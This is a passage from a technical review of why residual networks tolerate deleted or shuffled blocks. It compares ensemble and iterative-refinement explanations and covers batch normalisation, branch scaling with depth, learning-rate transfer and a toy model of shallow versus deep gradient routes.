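Shuffling has an even smaller effect under this explanation. In Dherin and Munn's expansion, the terms that use one branch are the same in any order. Order first matters in the terms that combine two branches, such as F₂′(z)F₁(z), which becomes F₁′(z)F₂(z) after a swap. If each branch changes the running sum by about a tenth and has a Jacobian of about the same size, deleting one branch changes the sum by about 0.1, while swapping two changes it by about 0.01.

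If the network covers a fixed distance in n steps, each step should shrink as n grows. Chang and colleagues found that the average branch output fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, so single blocks should matter less in deeper networks. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) provide some evidence for this. They reset one block of a trained network at a time to its random initial weights and averaged the resulting errors, leaving out the first block of each stage. On ImageNet, resetting a block raised the error of a 50-layer network from 34.7% to 38.5% on average, but that of a 152-layer network only from 31.7% to 32.4%.

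Small steps and an ensemble are not strictly incompatible, since one could call any sum of many small contributions an ensemble. But Reviewer 6 had already objected that the claim would then be too vacuous to test.

### Iterative refinement

Deleting a block does little damage because each block changes its input only slightly. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the blocks in a stage all work on the same set of features. The first block makes a rough estimate and each later block improves it. On this view, a new set of features appears only when the network moves to the next stage.

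They formalize this by requiring that the average of aₖ − A over all images be zero, where aₖ is the value of one feature after block k and A is the value the blocks are estimating. Each block's estimate may then be noisy, but it is not systematically too high or too low. The average output of each residual branch must therefore also be zero.

Greff and colleagues' condition answers a puzzle that Reviewer 6 raised. A block could add the same constant vector to the running sum for every image, and later blocks could learn to expect it. Deleting the block would then damage everything after it, but the experiments show no such damage. Under the condition, there is no constant to remove. Greff and colleagues think batch normalisation makes the condition more likely to hold.

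Greff and colleagues tested the condition on 5,000 ImageNet validation images in a 50-layer residual network. The average error of the estimates was close to zero in the first three stages, but in the fourth stage, which has only three blocks, the estimates were too low. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage, which they interpreted as convergence. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence, because any running sum gets closer to its final value as fewer steps remain.

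Greff and colleagues' proposal accounts for all three of Veit and colleagues' experiments. Deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which it can still use. Blocks within a stage can be reordered because they all read and write the same features. Downsampling blocks matter more because they start a new set of features. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still learn to depend on a particular order of refinements, in which case shuffling would do more harm.

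### Do blocks move down the loss?

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a direction. Write L(h) for the loss that results if the final classifier reads the running sum h directly. The last block adds F(h) to h, and a Taylor expansion gives

L(h + F(h)) = L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h + terms in F² and higher.

The dot product is negative when F(h) points in a direction that lowers the loss. Repeating the expansion for the earlier blocks, with hⱼ for the running sum that enters block j, gives

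final loss = L(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂L/∂hⱼ + smaller terms,

where the sum runs over block i and every block after it. Training lowers the final loss, so it encourages each branch to point downhill, against the gradient of the loss. Each block then acts like a small step of gradient descent on the activations instead of on the weights.

For example, suppose the running sum is h = 2 and the loss is (h − 5)², which is 9. The gradient is 2(2 − 5) = −6. If a branch outputs 0.5, the predicted change in the loss is 0.5 × (−6) = −3, while the true change is (2.5 − 5)² − 9 = −2.75. The difference of 0.25 is the F² term, which would be 25 times smaller if the branch output 0.1.

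The argument is sound when branches are small, but it rules out very little. If the loss falls in small steps from block i to the end, the dot products must add up to a negative number, whether the blocks refine an estimate or contribute separately to the prediction. The measurements are more informative. Jastrzębski and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each block's output and the gradient in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was negative in every block and most negative in the later ones.

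In the last block of the 110-layer network, however, the cosine was only about −0.1. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the number of activations in that layer, would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. The alignment is therefore real, but most of what the block adds points in other directions.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also deleted blocks from the four networks. Deleting any single block from the 110-layer network or from a wider, shallower one caused no drastic drop in accuracy, as in Veit and colleagues' experiment. The other two networks had no learned layers on the skip connections between stages. Deleting one of their first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks did little. The first blocks of these networks changed the running sum by up to twice its size. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks can build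 new features and that refinement happens mainly in later blocks.

They also looked at which images the late blocks affect. They called an example borderline if a change in probability of less than 10 percentage points would flip the answer to or from the correct category. The last few blocks corrected many of these examples but barely changed overall accuracy.

If late blocks refine their input, applying one repeatedly should refine it further. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of the trained network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on the roughly 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images in a test set of 10,000, but the loss on the test set increased.

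Sharing weights is a stricter test. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a 54-block network in which all blocks from the fifth onward shared weights within each stage. It performed badly until they gave each use of the shared block its own batch normalisation. The network then had an error of 6.62% with 570,000 parameters. An ordinary 18-block network with about as many parameters had an error of 6.99%, and an ordinary 54-block network with three times as many had 6.13%.

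Repeating the same step therefore recovered somewhat less than half of the benefit of going from 18 to 54 blocks, and letting the blocks differ provided the rest. Repeating the shared blocks more times, in a 182-layer network, raised the error again, to 6.97%. So the later blocks do somewhat similar work, but they are not interchangeable copies of one refinement step.

### Where the two views differ

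Much of the evidence fits both views, as the table shows.

| Finding | Paths as an ensemble | Iterative refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one block barely matters | Fits | Fits |
| Error rises smoothly with more deletions | Fits | Fits |
| Accuracy rises gradually over the last stage | Fits | Fits |
| Shuffling blocks within a stage does little harm | Unclear, since it creates untrained paths | Fits |
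| Blocks that start a stage matter most | Does not follow from counting paths | Fits |
| Repeating the last block corrects a few images | Does not follow | Fits, but the gain is tiny |
| A few blocks with parallel branches match many blocks in sequence | Fits | Does not follow |

The effect of a block's position best distinguishes the ensemble view from the refinement view. Some blocks matter more than others, and the most important are those that the refinement view predicts. Counting paths predicts that all blocks matter equally, because every block lies on exactly half of the paths. Abdi and Nahavandi's result, in the last row of the table, favours the ensemble view. The refinement view is consistent with this result if a block with several branches takes a larger step, but does not predict it.

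Refinement explains more of the deletion evidence than the ensemble view does, at least for the later blocks of a stage, but the comparison depends partly on what "ensemble" means. Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that a block whose output follows the negative gradient resembles gradient boosting, which builds an ensemble one model at a time and trains each new model to correct the combined output of the previous ones. Residual networks may be closer to this kind of ensemble than to a set of models that vote independently.

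This difference affects how deep the computation is. Independent voters can all compute their outputs at the same time, so a network made of them is shallow however many there are. In refinement, each block reads the sum that earlier blocks produced, so the steps happen in order, even if each one contributes very little.

### Training with missing blocks

Stochastic depth is a training method that removes blocks on purpose. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, decided at random, for each small batch of images, which blocks to bypass through their skip connections. Block ℓ of L stays active with probability

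pℓ = 1 − (ℓ/L)(1 − p_L),

where p_L is the probability for the last block, which they set to 0.5. Early blocks are nearly always present, and the last is present half the time. In a 54-block network, about 40 blocks are active in an average batch. At test time all 54 are active, and the network multiplies each branch's output by its pℓ to compensate for its absences during training.

Stochastic depth reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25% and saved about a quarter of the training time. It did not help on ImageNet, where the error was 21.98%, compared with 21.78% for ordinary training.

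Huang and colleagues interpret the method as training an ensemble of 2ᴸ networks with shared weights, where each batch updates one of them. "Ensemble" fits better here than in ordinary training, because the subnetworks are trained to classify images on their own. Their second explanation is that shorter networks pass stronger gradients to the early layers. Greff and colleagues suggest a third, that random removal discourages blocks from relying on each other's refinements. The improvement in error does not distinguish between these explanations.

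Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, mainly at the downsampling blocks. They took this as a sign that ordinary residual networks already do not depend on individual layers. In the reviews, Reviewer 5 replied that stochastic depth seemed to improve robustness considerably and that this part of the paper did not support the ensemble hypothesis.

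Deleting a single block is a poor test of whether stochastic depth makes a residual network more robust, because a residual network trained without it already survives single deletions and has little room to improve. Stochastic depth trains a network to work with about 14 blocks missing. A better comparison would delete 10 or 20 blocks from each network, since the one trained without stochastic depth fails at that point.

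### Losing any one layer

A network can work without any one of its layers and still need many of them. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly if some score ends above zero. The score starts at −5, and each of 54 blocks adds 0.2, so it ends at 5.8. Deleting any one block leaves 5.6, which is still correct, but the network needs at least 26 blocks to get above zero. If the starting score varies between images, the error also rises smoothly as more blocks are deleted, with no separate shallow networks involved.

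Redundancy leads to the same mistake. If two blocks do the same job, the network can lose either one but not both. Zhang and colleagues found something like this in a 152-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Resetting any one of the robust layers did almost no harm, but the network did not perform well when all of them were reset together. When they grouped the layers differently, they could reset about half of the layers at once with much less damage, so some of the redundancy was real.

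Deletion can also overstate how many layers a task needs, because the remaining layers have had no chance to adapt. Measuring the need directly requires training a smaller network. Zhang and colleagues removed every block except the first of each stage and then trained the remaining network. On CIFAR-10 its error was 9.2%, compared with 8.5% for the full 152-layer network, so the task needed few of the blocks. On ImageNet its error was 41.5%, compared with 31.7%, so the removed blocks mattered together, even though resetting a single block of the full network had raised the error by less than one point on average.

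## Why do residual networks start out shallow, and do they stay that way?

Each branch of a trained residual network adds little to the running sum, so deleting one block does little harm. Veit and colleagues observed that short paths dominate but did not explain why. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, traced part of the cause to batch normalisation, which makes most branches weak relative to their skip connections before training begins.

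### How batch normalisation weakens the branches

De and Smith tracked the variance of the activations (their average squared distance from the mean) through a network with random weights. They assumed one layer of weights per branch and used He initialisation, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. Each output is a sum of m weighted inputs, and ReLU halves the mean square of the inputs by setting the negative ones to zero. Without normalisation, the output variance of a newly initialised branch therefore equals its input variance, since m × (2/m) × ½ = 1.

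Because the weights are random with mean zero, the branch's output is uncorrelated with the running sum, and their variances add. Each block therefore doubles the variance. After 54 blocks the variance is 2⁵⁴ times its starting value, so a typical activation is about 134 million times larger.

Batch normalisation rescales the branch's input to a variance of 1, so the branch outputs a variance of about 1 however large the running sum is. Each block now adds 1 to the variance instead of doubling it. The running sum entering block ℓ has a variance of about ℓ, so the branch supplies about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of the block's output. That share is 1/2 in block 1, 1/10 in block 9 and 1/55 in block 54. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The same is true for the gradient, because a branch shrinks the backward signal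 by the same factor as the forward signal.

De and Smith checked the prediction in untrained networks. In a convolutional network given CIFAR-10 images, the variance grew in proportion to depth, though slightly more slowly than predicted.

### How long are the paths before training?

The shares give an estimate of path length at initialisation. If we weight each path by the variance it contributes, a path goes through branch ℓ with probability 1/(ℓ + 1), and the average number of branches on a path is

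1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/55 ≈ 3.6

for a network with 54 blocks. This is our illustration, not a result of De and Smith. Weighting by variance suits an untrained network, because its random weights leave the contributions of different paths uncorrelated.

The figure of 3.6 assumes that the variance grows from the first block to the last. Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, plotted the variance in an untrained 600-layer network and found that it grew steadily within each stage but fell back to about 1 at each downsampling block. In that design, the skip connection of a downsampling block contains a convolution with a normalised input, which undoes the growth. With three stages of 18 blocks and a reset at the start of each, the average path goes through 7.6 branches.

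Veit and colleagues weighted the paths in their trained network as if the path gradients were aligned. We can apply the same weighting to an untrained network by giving branch ℓ a gain of 1/√ℓ, the square root of the variance ratio. The mean path length is then 10.2 branches without resets and 14.7 with them. Without resets, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 5 to 16, compared with the 5 to 17 that Veit and colleagues measured after training.

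So the band of effective paths in the trained network looks much like the one that batch normalisation produces before any training. The comparison is rough, because De and Smith's derivation has one layer of weights per branch and the real network has two. But the similarity means the band by itself is poor evidence that gradient descent selected a shallow solution.

### Testing the explanation with SkipInit

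If batch normalisation helps mainly by weakening the branches, weakening them another way should also make deep networks trainable. De and Smith tested this with SkipInit, which removes batch normalisation and multiplies each branch's output by a learnable number α. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with seven runs per learning rate, and reported the mean of the best five runs at the best learning rate. In the table, d is the number of blocks, and "fails" means that accuracy never moved from its starting value at any learning rate from about 0.001 to 4. The last column is our calculation, again weighting paths by variance.

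| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers | Mean starting path length with 54 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 3.6 (7.6 with resets) |
| SkipInit, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | fails | fails | 27 |
| SkipInit, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 1.0 |
| SkipInit, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 0 |
| No normalisation, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | fails | 27 |

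In the last row, dividing by √2 cancels the doubling, so the activations no longer explode, but the branch and the skip connection still contribute equally. This network trained poorly at 100 layers and not at all at 1,000. Keeping the forward signal at a stable size is therefore not enough, and deep networks trained well only when the branches started weak. De and Smith also found that versions with normalisation on the skip path were untrainable at large depths. This fits the same explanation, because normalising there does not weaken the branch relative to the skip connection.

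Batch normalisation does more than weaken the residual branches. On ImageNet, a 50-layer SkipInit network matched the accuracy of the normalised one at a batch size of 256 (74.9% against 75.0%) but fell behind at 4,096 (70.8% against 74.9%). De and Smith attribute this gap to a second benefit of batch normalisation, that it allows larger learning rates.

Given these results, the shallow start is partly a design choice. An engineer can start the same network at a mean path length of 27, 3.6 or 0 by changing one normalisation layer or one number per block. However, the longest of these made very deep networks untrainable.

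### Do the paths get longer during training?

Littwin and Wolf argue that residual networks start out shallow but need not stay that way. In their analysis, the dominant path length is a fraction β/(1 + β) of the network's depth, where β is the module gain. In a 100-layer network, that is about 9 layers when β is 0.1, 33 when it is 0.5 and 67 when it is 2. At a common initialisation, β equals the probability that a ReLU is on, so the dominant path length is less than half the depth. β is also proportional to the overall scale of the weights, so larger weights alone can shift a network from short paths to long ones.

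They then ask what gradient descent does to that scale. Batch normalisation includes a learnable multiplier for each layer, which starts at 1. Littwin and Wolf analyse a network with a single skip connection, so that there are only two path lengths, and write the loss as a shallow part plus a deep part. The multiplier of a skipped layer affects only the deep part. Suppose the loss is momentarily flat with respect to that multiplier. One gradient step on the weights then tilts it, and the next step increases the multiplier if

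‖g_deep‖² + g_deep · g_shallow > 0,

where the two g's are the gradients of the two parts with respect to the weights. This must hold whenever the deep gradient is larger than the shallow one. Once the shallow path stops improving, its gradient is small, so the multipliers on the deep path grow and the weight moves to longer paths.

The argument relies on strong assumptions from the theory of spin glasses. Littwin and Wolf treat the inputs on different paths as independent Gaussian variables. They also assume that the network has a limited number of distinct weights, which have a fixed total size and are spread almost evenly over its connections. They acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold, though the result on dominant path length does not need the inputs to be independent Gaussian variables.

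In a small experiment, they trained a 10-layer residual network to tell 50 Gaussian distributions apart and found that the batch normalisation multipliers rose during training. In a network without batch normalisation, the norm of the weights rose. They did not measure how much of the gradient came from paths of each length in either network.

Increasing all the multipliers together also lengthens paths only slightly, because it strengthens both the branches and the running sum to which later branches are added. In our variance calculation for 54 blocks, doubling every multiplier raises the mean path length only from 3.6 to 4.2, and no common increase can raise it above 4.6. For larger multipliers to lengthen paths much, those in later blocks would have to grow faster than those in earlier blocks.

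Chang and colleagues measured tiny branch outputs in trained 110-layer networks, which is evidence that branches can also shrink. The first block of each stage was an exception, which fits the variance reset. But De and Smith's rule predicts that the second block's output would still be about 70% as large as its input, rather than tiny, so training seems to have weakened the branches of those networks further. One possible cause is weight decay, which Littwin and Wolf's theorems do not cover.

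The alignment that Li and Papyan saw emerge during training can increase the effective path length even if no branch gets stronger. If the gains stayed at their initial values while the path gradients became fully aligned, the mean path length in our 54-block calculation would rise from 3.6 to 10.2. The increase would probably be smaller in real networks, because only a few directions align.

### A network that starts with no depth at all

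*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a network that starts shallow but doesn't stay that way. ReZero is close to SkipInit with α = 0. Each block computes x + αF(x), and α starts at zero, so the whole network starts as the identity function.

In their toy model, every layer has one neuron, and all L layers share one weight w and one α. The network computes

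output = (1 + αw)ᴸ × input.

With w and α both near 1, the output roughly doubles at each layer, so the learning rate must be exponentially small in the depth L for training to be stable. If α starts at 0, the gradient with respect to w is initially zero, and the first step changes only α. The learning rate then needs to shrink only polynomially with L.

A five-layer version trained to multiply its input by 50 converged to αw ≈ 1.2, since (1 + 1.2)⁵ is about 50. Every path in this model points the same way, so the one-number model of path length applies exactly, with β = αw. The mean path length rises from 0 at the start of training to 2.7 of the 5 branches, more than half the depth.

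The result depends on the task and the depth. By the same arithmetic, a 54-layer version that multiplies by 50 would need αw ≈ 0.075 and have a mean path length of 3.8 branches. With more layers, the mean approaches ln 50 ≈ 3.9. In this toy model, the amplification the task requires limits the path length, so extra depth mostly makes each step smaller.

Bachlechner and colleagues also used ReZero to fit the CIFAR-10 training set with fully connected networks of up to 10,000 layers, and to train transformers with 120 layers. Results for convolutional networks were mixed. ReZero lowered the CIFAR-10 error of a 110-layer network from 6.24% to 5.93% but raised the error of a 56-layer network from 6.27% to 6.58%. Brock and colleagues note that networks with zero-initialised branches and no normalisation tend to generalise worse than well-tuned normalised ones, even when they train well.

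### How fast should branches shrink as networks get deeper?

Designers can also fix the branch scale in advance, whereas SkipInit and ReZero learn it. In Dherin and Munn's Residual Expansion Theorem, the number of terms that combine k branches grows roughly as nᵏ/k! for n blocks. They therefore derived a fixed scale of 1/n, which turns these growing sums into averages, and compared it with 1/√n on CIFAR-10.

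| Branch scale | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1, without normalisation | 85.2% | fails | fails |
| 1/n, without normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| 1/√n, without normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n does worse at depth because it suppresses the terms with several branches too much. In a separate test with 16 blocks, training diverged at every scale they tried above 1/√n, which is 0.25 here. At a scale of zero, which leaves only the encoder and decoder, the network could not fit the training data. Between zero and 0.25, larger scales fitted the data better and gave higher test accuracy.

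One weakness of the comparison is that the best learning rate η also depends on the branch scale s. In plain gradient descent, the gradient of a branch's weights contains a factor s, and the effect of the weight change is multiplied by s again when the branch's output is added to the running sum. One step therefore changes the running sum by about ηs² per block, or ηns² across all n blocks if the changes add up. This total is η at any depth when s = 1/√n, but η/n when s = 1/n, so in the second case the learning rate should grow in proportion to n. Dherin and Munn tried learning rates only up to 0.5 at every depth, so their 1,000-block network with s = 1/n may have learned too slowly.

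The rule is different for Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The gradient's size then cancels out, and the total change is about ηns. The same learning rate therefore works at every depth when s = 1/n, but it has to shrink as 1/√n when s = 1/√n.

### Learning rates that transfer across depth

Much recent work looks for a combination of branch scale and learning rate that engineers can tune on a shallow network and reuse on a deep one. In CIFAR-10 experiments in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), the best learning rate for convolutional networks with unscaled branches fell from 0.53 at depth 3 to 0.068 at depth 24, and deeper networks diverged. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) derives a similar decline for unnormalised networks that weaken their branches through smaller initial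 weights instead of a multiplier. Their stable learning rate falls as L^(−3/2) for L layers, so ten times the depth needs a learning rate about 32 times smaller.

Early work favoured scaling the residual branches by 1/√L, where L is the depth. Experiments in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) found that this scale let learning rates carry over between depths on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that normalisation layers alone gave only part of the benefit. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) adds a rule for scaling the learning rate. In its experiments with Adam, the best learning rate shifted with depth when only the branches were scaled.

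Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested the two scales in transformer language models with 2 to 128 layers and reached the opposite conclusion. Only the 1/L scale, with its matching learning-rate rule, kept the best learning rate stable as depth changed. They call the full set of rules CompleteP.

Their explanation concerns how much each branch can learn. Suppose a branch multiplies its input by two weights, W₂W₁. A training step changes both weights, and the resulting change in the branch's output has a part that is linear in the weight changes and a part that contains the product ΔW₁ΔW₂. For a branch scale of L^(−α) and learning rates that keep the total change stable, the linear part has size 1/L and the product part has size L^(α−2), so the ratio of the product part to the linear part is L^(α−1). With α = 1 this ratio is the same at any depth. With α = ½ it shrinks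 as 1/√L, so in a very deep network each branch still changes the output but behaves almost as a linear function of its own weights, which researchers call lazy learning.

This argument does not apply to branches with a single layer of weights, because their output is linear in the weights. This difference may explain why theorists still use both 1/√L and 1/L. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, scale one-layer branches by 1/√L and find that training and test results on CIFAR-10 improve with depth, while unscaled networks eventually overfit. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) also scales one-layer branches by 1/√L. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, analyse two-layer branches scaled by 1/L, with a gradient descent learning rate proportional to L. They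 prove that training converges to a well-defined limit as depth and width grow, and that each layer's own weights account for a lasting share of the change in its features.

For transformers, the evidence now leans toward scaling residual branches by 1/L, where L is the depth. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that this rule also works for optimisers other than Adam. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives the same rule and shows that branches that shrink faster than 1/L vanish in the infinite-depth limit, so the network learns nothing through them.

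Of the fixed positive scales discussed here, 1/L gives the shallowest start. With 54 blocks, the average path in the untrained network goes through about 0.02 branches when paths are weighted by variance, so nearly all the signal takes the skip connections. But the changes that training makes are not random. In Dey and colleagues' scheme, each block's update moves the running sum by about 1/L, so if all L updates point the same way, their total does not shrink with depth. If each branch ends with a gain of g/L along a shared direction, the mean path length approaches g as L grows. Training sets g, so the initial mean path length does not determine the final one.

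Deeper models still did worse than shallower, wider ones of the same size. Dey and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the word embeddings) in different shapes. With CompleteP, a model with 32 layers reached a validation loss of 2.286 and a narrower one with 179 layers reached 2.330. Without depth scaling, the losses were 2.302 and 2.386. CompleteP reduced the computation by 34% at 179 layers and 12% at 32, so training with the wrong settings explained part of the deep models' apparent disadvantage, but not all of it.

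## How could short gradient paths lead training to a shallow solution?

A residual network starts out close to the identity function, so early in training most of the gradient arrives along short paths. This does not settle whether the trained network is shallow. A trained network can be shallow or deep in at least three senses, and short gradient paths affect each one differently.

### Three senses of depth

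The simplest measure of depth is the number of layers that change the output. Readout depth is the first layer from which a simple classifier can recover the final answer. Composition depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose a 30-layer language model has to name the birthplace of a book's author. It can find the author and then look up their birthplace, or it can recall the birthplace directly from the book's title. The table compares these solutions with two others that use every layer.

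| What the network does | Layers that change the output | Readout depth | Composition depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 recalls the birthplace from the title | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Layer 5 finds the author, layer 6 the birthplace | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Layer 5 finds the author, layer 25 the birthplace | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Every layer adds a vote that depends only on the input | 30 | close to 30 | 1 |
| Every layer carries out one step of a 30-step procedure | 30 | 30 | 30 |

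A bias toward short gradient paths could directly favour solutions with low composition depth. A branch that writes straight to the output gets a useful gradient immediately, while branches that must work together get little gradient until each does something useful.

There is no similar reason for the bias to reduce the number of layers the network uses. The skip connections give every branch a path of length zero from the output, so all 30 layers can learn to contribute directly. The result would resemble the network of votes, which has a composition depth of one but uses every layer and has a late readout depth. A strong bias against composition could therefore still produce a network in which many layers change the output or the answer appears late.

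### A shallow route and a deep route

A toy model of our own shows how the bias works. The running sum is a vector, so branches can write to different parts of it. One branch multiplies the input, which is 1, by s and adds the result to the part that the network outputs. Another branch multiplies the input by a and writes to a part that the output ignores. A later branch reads that part, multiplies it by b and adds the result to the output. The network computes

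output = s + ab.

The route s has a composition depth of one and the route ab has a depth of two. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − s − ab)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

ds/dt = r, da/dt = rb, db/dt = ra,

where r = 1 − s − ab is the remaining error.

Suppose the shallow weight s starts at 0 and the deep weights a and b both start at a small value ε. The gradient update to s is proportional to the error, but the update to each deep weight is proportional to the error times the other deep weight, which is still small. With ε = 0.1, the output of the shallow route initially grows 50 times as fast as that of the deep route.

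The weights a and b stay equal, so dividing their rate of change by that of s gives da/ds = a, and therefore a = εe^s. Training stops when the error is zero, which means s + ε²e^(2s) = 1. The table gives the solution for three starting values, along with the time each route needs to reach 0.9 when it learns the task alone.

| ε | Final share of the shallow route | Shallow route alone | Deep route alone |
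|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 2.3 | 5.7 |

When both routes can produce the answer and ε is small, the shallow route ends up producing nearly all of it. Both s = 1 with ab = 0 and s = 0 with ab = 1 fit the target perfectly, so the loss alone does not favour either. This happens because s learns first, and once s has removed the error, a and b no longer receive any gradient.

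A larger starting value ε weakens the preference for the shallow route. With ε = 0.5, the deep route supplies 0.25 at the beginning, and the two routes split the remaining 0.75 fairly evenly. In a real network, ε stands for how useful a chain of branches happens to be before training, not for the size of the weights, because branches start with random weights of ordinary size.

If only the deep route works, the bias just delays learning. The deep route alone reaches 0.9 at time 3.4 for ε = 0.1, and each tenfold cut in ε adds another 2.3. The delay is longer when few examples need the deep route. If one example in ten needs it and the shallow route handles the others, the average gradient on a and b is ten times smaller, and the deep route reaches 0.9 only at time 34. Training may well stop before the deep route is learned.

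### What changes the outcome

A longer deep route strengthens the bias toward the shallow one. If the deep route is a product of three weights that all start at 0.1, the shallow route ends up supplying 99.9% of the answer. Trained alone, the three-weight route reaches 0.9 at about time 10, or about time 100 if the weights start at 0.01.

A larger target weakens the bias toward the shallow route. In the deep route, a and b each make the other grow faster, so the deep route grows faster than the shallow one once ab exceeds ½. With ε = 0.1 and a target of 10, the shallow route ends up contributing only about a third of the answer.

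The slow start also requires both deep weights to be small. If a starts at 0 and b at 1, the error reaches a without being scaled down, and the shallow route ends with 46%. If both start at exactly 0, neither ever changes.

The choice of optimiser may matter most for language models, which usually train with Adam or a variant of it. An idealised Adam cancels out the size of each gradient, so all three weights take equal steps. With ε = 0.1, the shallow route then ends with 56% instead of 93.5%, and the deep route alone reaches 0.9 slightly sooner than the shallow one. Real Adam takes smaller steps when a gradient keeps changing sign between batches, so a weak and noisy gradient would bring back some of the delay. Still, the toy model suggests the bias is considerably weaker under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

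### Where the inference fails

The argument for a shallow solution is that training adjusts the weights through short paths and therefore builds a function out of short paths. That conclusion does not follow, because the length of a gradient path counts only the branches between a weight and the output, while composition depth also counts the branches before the weight.

In the toy model, the gradient reaches b along a path of length zero, as it does s. Only the gradient of a passes through another branch. The weight b learns slowly because its input is small, not because its gradient path is long. If an earlier branch already produced something useful, b could use it immediately, and the computation would become deeper without a long gradient path.

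If the model is changed slightly so that the first branch writes to the part that the network outputs and the second branch reads that same part, the network computes a + ab, or (1 + b)a. The weight a is then useful with or without b. Even if both weights start at 0, a grows immediately, and b follows as its input grows. Training ends with a = 0.79 and b = 0.27, so the two-step term ab makes up 21% of the output. In the original model, the same start leaves the deep route at zero forever.

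Short gradient paths imply that training will find a shallow function only if a shallow solution fits the data, the intermediate results of the deep solution are useless on their own, and the deep route starts out weak. A task in which edges help to recognise shapes, and shapes help to recognise objects, fails the second condition because each stage already gives some information about the answer. The parity of ten bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) meets it, since for random bits the parity of the first five gives no information about the parity of all ten.

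### Parallel routes in deep linear networks

Theorists have studied the same kind of competition in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear function between them. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes how the routes through such a network determine what it learns first, and allows gates to switch routes on and off. The published model closest to the s + ab model is in Kim and Lee's *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026). It adds up the outputs of several routes, which may have different numbers of layers. Under gradient flow, the shallowest route learns fastest and absorbs the signal, as in the toy model.

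A route that gets ahead early can also end up learning more than another route of equal depth. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), a temporary deficit in one of two routes early in training made the other learn more of the feature, and the effect grew as the depth increased from 2 to 13 layers.

Kim and Lee then show that ordinary gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size, can undo part of this. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a solution only if the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, is below 2/η. For two routes of 20 layers each and a target of 1, the sharpness is 20 if the solution uses one route and 10.7 if it uses both equally. At learning rates above 0.1, the weights first move toward the one-route solution, then oscillate and shift the signal to the other route until the sharpness is low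 enough. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear network with two routes of three layers each.

When the routes differ in depth, the flattest solution still gives the shallowest one the largest share. Kim and Lee's formula for the sharpness of a solution is

Σ L_h σ_h^(2 − 2/L_h),

where L_h is the number of layers in route h and σ_h is its contribution. With a two-layer route, a three-layer route and a target of 1, the flattest solution puts one eighth of the signal on the three-layer route, by our arithmetic. For the s + ab model the formula gives 1 + 2ab, which is smallest when the deep route is unused. Large steps would therefore strengthen the shallow bias in that model. Kim and Lee's effect brings back some depth only when the shortest route has at least two layers of weights. Residual networks meet this condition, because even a route through one branch includes the layers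 at the network's start and end.

The delay for a deep route also has a limit if its weights start large enough, a condition that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) call crucial for fast deep learning. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, they found that under this condition, and with the best learning rate for each depth, an infinitely deep linear network needs only a finite number of extra training steps compared with a shallow one. They tested the prediction on MNIST with networks of 3 to 100 layers. The limit applies to the number of training steps, and each step takes more computation in a deeper network.

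### Incremental learning

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied how depth affects which features a network learns first. They write each weight σ of a linear model as w^N, so that N plays the role of depth, and rescale the loss so that different depths learn on similar time scales. Under gradient flow, a weight with target σ* then grows at the rate

dσ/dt = σ^(2 − 2/N) (σ* − σ).

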